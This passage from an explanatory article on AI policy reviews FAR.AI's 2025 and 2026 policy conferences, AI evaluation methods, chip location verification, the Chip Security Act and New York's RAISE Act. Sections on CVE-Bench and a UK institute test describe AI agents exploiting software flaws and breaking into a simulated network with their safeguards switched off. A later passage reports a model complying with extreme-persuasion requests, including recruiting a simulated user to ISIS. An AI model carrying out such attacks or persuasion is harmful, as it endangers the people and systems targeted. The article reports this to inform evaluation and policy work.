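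Beall's programme also has conflicting aims. He said America should win a commercial and military race with China, but that a separate race to AGI "cannot be won with China—only survived". The same chips, companies and researchers serve both races, so each measure to win the first would make China less willing to trust an agreement about the second. A treaty would also need the kind of verification between rivals that Trager discussed, and Beall did not say how it would work.

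By contrast, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator assumed that AI is powerful but comparable to earlier technologies. His talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025), took this premise from *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Ramzanali divided the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and thought policymakers were neglecting cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of that market. They also design chips, build models and invest in AI companies, and he said they had given the companies they invested in priority over other start-ups for computing power.

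Governments can address this by requiring cloud services to work with one another, so that customers can switch (interoperability), or to offer every customer the same terms (non-discrimination). If that fails, they can bar a cloud company from owning businesses that compete with its customers (structural separation). Ramzanali cited as a precedent the American railways, which controlled 90% of the coal market around 1900. He said this was why the states, and then Congress, passed laws against discriminatory pricing.

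The real sequence was slower and less tidy. States began to regulate railway rates in the 1870s, and Congress followed in 1887. Congress didn't forbid railways to carry most goods that they produced themselves until 1906. That ban is the nearest precedent for structural separation. The tools took more than thirty years to work. The delay is no objection to them if AI is a normal technology, but it is a serious one if Beall is even roughly right about the time available. Competition law also has little to offer against a system that its owner can't control.

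Beall's measures carry the opposite risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, it will bring the same harms as past technologies, such as inequality, and drastic steps to control superintelligent AI would make those harms much worse. Nationalisation, for example, would concentrate power even further. The choice therefore depends partly on which mistake would be harder to undo.

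It also depends on how fast people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow adoption. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* discusses an intermediate position from the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted that AI was changing the labour market slowly but thought that its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons might justify extraordinary measures. Treating the two separately seems better, since a whole economy has to reorganise before AI replaces most jobs, whereas one small group can carry out an attack. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan called AI transformative but still expected people and organisations to set the pace of its effects.

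Some measures make sense on either view. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, and Beall wanted classified tests so that officials would know what to expect.

### Testing AI systems

The secure facility that Gleave proposed would let weapons experts run such tests, but someone would have to decide what the developer may learn from the results. If the dangerous answers are classified, the developer's engineers may learn that their model failed without seeing what they have to fix. Employees with security clearances could solve this, but small developers may have none.

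Laws often call for an "audit" or "red teaming" without saying what the tester should do. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025) that companies can satisfy such a law with a box-ticking exercise. After studying what she put at hundreds of assessments, her team sorted them by how independent the assessor was and by how narrow the inquiry was. The second scale has four steps:

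| Scope | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | Looks for any harm, including unforeseen ones |
| Structured | Works through a set list of harms |
| Focused | Investigates one harm in depth |
| Specific | Checks one precise measurement or claim |

A New York City law, for instance, requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. The main measure is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If it picks 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. Employers can compare these ratios, but an auditor who calculates nothing else will miss other kinds of discrimination. The law also sets no minimum ratio, which supports Bogen's advice to decide in advance how to respond to a bad result.

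Outsiders can criticise a company freely but often can't see enough of its systems, while its own staff have access but less freedom to speak. Bogen therefore wanted several kinds of assessment, with the most independent reserved for where they matter most. This is sensible, though lawmakers would still have to decide where that is, which is hard.

Kevin Wei of RAND, presenting slides by his colleague Ella Guest, described AI evaluation methods as a ladder in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (2025). Multiple-choice questions are at the bottom, followed by free-response questions and then long tasks that a model must complete largely by itself. Trials that compare what people can do with and without an AI model are at the top. Each step up is more realistic and requires more money, time and expertise.

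Wei also advised testers to choose abilities that policymakers already care about and can act on, even if those are not the most worrying. Officials may have only a minute to read the result, so testers should tie it to a specific risk and a possible response. This advice could lead testers to neglect a threat because no existing law covers it. Wei's suggestion of agreed risk thresholds is easier to accept. Without them, each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and nobody may notice how much the danger has grown overall.

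Even a realistic test of scientific skill may miss much of what an attacker needs. Olivia Shoemaker of the consultancy Frontier Design pointed out in *Sandpaper Socks* (2025) that a terrorist group also has to avoid the police, choose a target and deliver a weapon to it. The group might prefer a less lethal chemical that is easier to hide. Her company therefore includes counterterrorism specialists and science-fiction novelists alongside scientists in its exercises. Most of the work is confidential, so she could give only hypothetical examples, and outsiders can't judge how much the novelists add.

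Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation gave some historical support for her argument in *14 Ways of Looking at AI* (2025). The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $500,000 to carry out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a billion dollars and highly trained recruits, yet its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, far fewer than it intended. Most terrorists have stayed with guns and explosives.

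Ben Cottier of Epoch AI warned against skipping thorough testing, even though it is expensive. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025), he explained that reasoning models do better the more computing they use, so finding out what they can do may cost millions of dollars a year. But the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. A year after a model first manages a task at a cost of $1,000, the same task would cost about $111 at the slow end of that range and $1.11 at the fast end. Testers who can't afford the first price may therefore learn of a dangerous ability only when many people can afford it. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price was falling about 13-fold a year, near the slow end of the range.

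Spending more does not guarantee a better measurement, however. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes one agent that scored 28.5% on a benchmark for $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. A low score may mean only that the testers set the agent up badly.

### CVE-Bench and AI hacking

Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had found the same problem with tests of hacking. Many used training puzzles for security professionals or flaws that researchers had picked by hand. AI agents succeeded about 60% of the time on one such set, but that rate was a poor predictor of how they would do elsewhere. For *CVE-Bench* (2025), his team took critical software flaws from a public American database, using a fixed range of dates and only open-source programs that the team could run itself.

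The team rebuilt 40 vulnerable systems in isolated virtual containers, as Kang had explained in a talk that April. It defined eight kinds of attack, such as shutting a website down or logging in as its administrator without a password, and wrote a program for each system that checked whether an attack had worked. A human expert vetted every task. Kang considered this vetting essential because more than half the tasks in some tests of AI agents contain errors.

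OpenAI's GPT-4o exploited up to about 15% of the 40 flaws (roughly six) when it had a description of them, and about 10% (roughly four) when it did not. That difference is too small to show how much the description helped. The team ran the experiment about six months before the conference, and Kang said newer models were already doing better.

In November 2025, the computer scientist Dawn Song reported in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* that AI models were finding previously unknown flaws for a few dollars each, while hospitals took an average of 471 days to install a fix. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* describes two harder tests built since then, which measure whether an AI agent can turn a flaw into a working attack, up to taking complete control of a computer.

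In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, they did original security research to get in, which is far more advanced than GPT-4o's result of four flaws in 40. Cottier's warning about cheap access also applies here, since almost any criminal group can afford $168.

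### War, access and power supply

Carson doubted that AI would revolutionize warfare and thought policymakers were neglecting the simpler predictive systems that already affect who gets credit and how police work. American forces have since used advanced AI tools in the war that began in February 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, though wide use alone would not show that AI had revolutionized warfare.

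Steve Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology feared in *National Security & Defense* (2025) that China, whose commanders lack combat experience, might rely too heavily on AI in a crisis. He also worried that people everywhere would gradually lose the ability to make decisions without AI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute argued in *AI-Military Integration Under President Trump* (2025) that Pentagon AI policy had barely changed between Trump and Biden. In his view, competition with China, the need to modernise and Silicon Valley's growing influence shape that policy more than any president's principles do.

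Two speakers discussed who can use AI and how AI companies depend on each other. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face asked whether people can actually use a model, not just whether its developer has released it. Some free models need more computing power than most people can afford, while anyone can type into ChatGPT. Sarah Cen of Stanford University is using public records to map the links between AI companies, and reported in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) that companies sometimes describe the same deal differently in press releases and official filings.

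Carson estimated that AI data centres would soon need the output of about 75 more nuclear reactors, although about 57 running constantly could supply 500 terawatt-hours, his highest estimate of their annual consumption. Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress blamed slow permits more than any shortage of energy. In *Compute in America* (2025), he proposed "special compute zones", where the government would speed up approval of power projects for companies that met security standards. In *Hydropower* (2025), Charles Yang of the Center for Industrial Strategy recommended adding turbines to existing US dams, only 3% of which generate power.

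## What followed the conference

The conference led directly to a set of recordings, an essay by Toner and a second conference. Two bills that its speakers had promoted also advanced over the next eighteen months, one in Congress and one in New York, but there is no public evidence that the conference influenced either.

### Recordings and publications

FAR.AI published the recorded talks on its website and on YouTube. Four weeks after the event, Toner turned her talk into an essay for her newsletter.

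Other publications came out at about the same time but were not products of the conference. Gleave cited CNAS's smuggling report onstage, so it was largely finished by then. The Oxford institute's assessment of verification between states appeared a month later, which left very little time to plan and write it after the conference.

### The second conference

FAR.AI held TIAP 2026 in Washington on 30 and 31 March, with the same three partners and similar confidentiality rules. Attendance rose from over 150 to over 200. The programme was also broader. The event page, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP) Conference 2026* (2026), lists sessions on child safety and on whether federal law should override state AI laws, alongside chip security and export controls. Janet Egan of CNAS, which had no named speaker in 2025, interviewed the former White House cybersecurity official Anne Neuberger.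 Jack Mallery represented Nvidia, whose chips most of the hardware proposals concern, though FAR.AI left his session out of its recap.

Foster returned to give a keynote. He again argued for location checks and for democracies to govern compute together, and added a warning that AI agents could shorten a bank run from days to minutes. He also complained that AI policy passes through seven House committees, none of them devoted to information technology.

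Bucknall took up a problem he had mentioned only briefly in 2025. People who use a model over the internet can't tell which version they are getting. A company may switch between versions, run a compressed and less accurate one at busy times, or update the model without notice. An outside test is of little use if the public later gets a different model from the one tested. His remedies included requiring companies to disclose changes and having the chip attest to the model it is running.

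Dominic Rizzo of zeroRISC presented open-source "roots of trust", small security circuits that check a device's software before it runs. The OpenTitan project has already put them into Chromebooks and data centres. An open design could ease one problem with verification between rivals, since a Chinese inspector could read the blueprint instead of trusting an American chipmaker. The inspector would still have to confirm that the finished chip matched the blueprint. Rizzo wanted lawmakers to encourage adoption by protecting chipmakers who follow agreed practices from liability, rather than relying on penalties alone.

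Anka Reuel of Stanford University, who had led the survey of open problems with Bucknall, argued that many tests of AI agents are too weak for the decisions that rest on them. One agent that screened people for benefits had a reported accuracy of 90%, but its true accuracy could have been anywhere from 72% to 100%. If chance were the only source of uncertainty, a range that wide would imply a test of only about ten cases. The single figure also doesn't show how often the agent rejected people who qualified or accepted people who didn't, which are very different mistakes. Her other example was HealthBench, a set of medical questions that OpenAI used to support its claim that GPT-5 could help people make decisions about their health. Nobody had shown that a model's score predicted patients' outcomes.

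Two other speakers described problems with rules and tests already in use. Aarne had argued in 2025 that governments need a standard before they can require verifiability, and Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab showed how long writing one can take. The European bodies writing formal standards for the EU's AI Act began in 2021 and missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A separate code of practice, drafted under expert chairs, took less than a year. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90% of requests for extreme persuasion, including one to recruit a simulated user to the terrorist group ISIS. Several rival models and Google's next version complied with almost none. Companies evidently know how to fix this fault, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro without fixing it.

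FAR.AI's two recaps differ sharply in tone. In July 2025 its staff wrote that the first conference had shown viable technical solutions to be "within reach". In April 2026, in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, they used the heading "Governing AI Requires Tools We Don't Yet Have". The statements are partly about different tools. The earlier one mostly concerned chip tracking and verification, and the later one evaluations, standards and companies' safety frameworks. Both also suit FAR.AI, which does this research and runs events about it, so the change in tone is only weak evidence that the field's prospects had worsened.

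### The workshop on verification

On 17 May, seven weeks after TIAP 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop in San Francisco on verifying AI development, alongside a major computer-security conference. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended. The only documented link to TIAP is FAR.AI's advertisement for the workshop at the end of its TIAP 2026 recap. FAR.AI's write-up of the workshop, *AViD Workshop 2026*, does not mention TIAP.

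The subjects overlapped a good deal, however. Much of the discussion was about Bucknall's question of how to prove which version of a model is running. FAR.AI considered this technically manageable and commercially useful. Companies would also want such proof because it would reveal an employee or intruder who had tampered with a model.

Participants discussed three main approaches. Confidential computing is the most developed, but current versions are generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the weights. Producing one used to take many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, though Bing-Jyue Chen, from Daniel Kang's laboratory, described rapid progress over the previous two years.

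The remaining method is to run the model again on the same input and compare the outputs. This is hard because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and does the same after adding the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Chips that do many sums in parallel may do them in a different order each time, so an honest company's output may not match the check exactly. Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that deals with this.

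None of these methods would be enough by itself against a hostile state that controlled the data centre. Some participants therefore favoured measuring chips from outside, for instance by their power consumption. Such measurements are imprecise, which could make them more acceptable to a rival because they reveal fewer secrets.

### The Chip Security Act

The bill that would require Foster's location checks was already before Congress when he spoke in 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May, and Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga were among those who introduced a House version that month, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shortly before, Foster had told Reuters that he wanted regulators to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Of these, the draft required only tracking. *The Architecture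 of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that it barred features that could disable a chip without due process and left more invasive controls to a feasibility study.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill almost unanimously in late March 2026, days before TIAP 2026. It would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and could either require chips to answer location signals or accept periodic inspections of the buyer's site. The bill could therefore become law without requiring the check that Foster described.

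Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared this text with the original. Rehman has no legal training, but quotes the provisions at length:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
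| Action after the assessment | Commerce must require suitable mechanisms | Commerce may require them, within two years |

If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030, nearly three years after Beall's thousand days end. Rehman also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", not random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Foster's story of the Singapore data centre suggests this is a real weakness. The database of chip locations he wanted is optional in the bill.

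The main public argument has been over whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview, in which he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Foster has an obvious interest in saying that his bill is practical.

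Other evidence supports him, at least partly. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification by software is "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a program that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia uses the program in its new checks on overseas cloud providers.

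But tracking a cooperative customer's chips is much easier than catching a smuggler, and Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. As the industry says, nobody has tested location checks on a large scale against determined smugglers. Its demand that the technology first be validated "at a global deployment scale" is unreasonable, however, because that would require the deployment it opposes. "Potentially infeasible" is also a stronger objection to compulsory location signals than to the whole bill, because the March text allows inspections and calls only for feasible techniques.

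The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga had proposed adding it to the previous year's version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, without success. In July 2026 lawmakers tried again to add it, along with two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

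The three bills gained momentum in November. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed.

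As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so the Chip Security Act, though close to passing, was not yet law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Marketplace that there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

Foster is still pursuing licensing. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate. Licensing will probably meet more resistance than tracking because of the risk to honest customers.

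### New York's RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores gave the conference's main talk on state law (FAR.AI's 2025 recap wrongly calls him a state senator). Bores, who was expecting his first child, said that with AI the world can change completely during a pregnancy. He argued that state legislatures are nimble enough to keep up, citing his own Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as an example. FAR.AI summarised the Act in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* as requiring safety plans and third-party audits for big AI companies.

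Bores had introduced the bill in March 2025. Both chambers passed it on 12 June, eleven days after the conference ended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that the legislature amend it, which it did early in 2026. The amendments made the act similar to a law that California had adopted in September 2025.

The final law applies to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the legislature originally approved. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

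The final law dropped the requirement for compliance audits, though a developer has to explain in its plan how it uses outside assessors. The state will therefore depend heavily on what companies report about themselves, a problem that audits would have addressed. A badly defined audit might not have helped much, however, as Bogen's account of the New York City hiring law suggests.

Bores was right that a state can act quickly. His RAISE Act passed in about three months, whereas the Chip Security Act was still pending after a year and a half. But the amended RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, 22 months after he introduced it. The federal government may also limit what states can do. Shortly before Hochul signed the act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

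### Did the conference influence either bill?

No public source, including FAR.AI's own recaps, credits the conference with any part of either bill. The sponsors had introduced both bills before they spoke there. The RAISE Act passed eleven days after the conference, in the last weeks of a legislative session that ends in June, when New York's legislature normally passes many of its bills.

The later changes are also hard to attribute to the conference. Congress lengthened the deadlines in the Chip Security Act and made its stronger measures optional, and New York dropped the audits and cut the fines. In both cases lawmakers moved away from what the speakers had wanted. Marketplace attributes the chip bills' revival in late 2026 to the Nvidia scandal.

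Private conversations could still have had some effect, for example by making a congressional aide more confident that location checks would work. The Chatham House Rule would have let an aide say publicly that an idea came from the conference, but no one appears to have done so.
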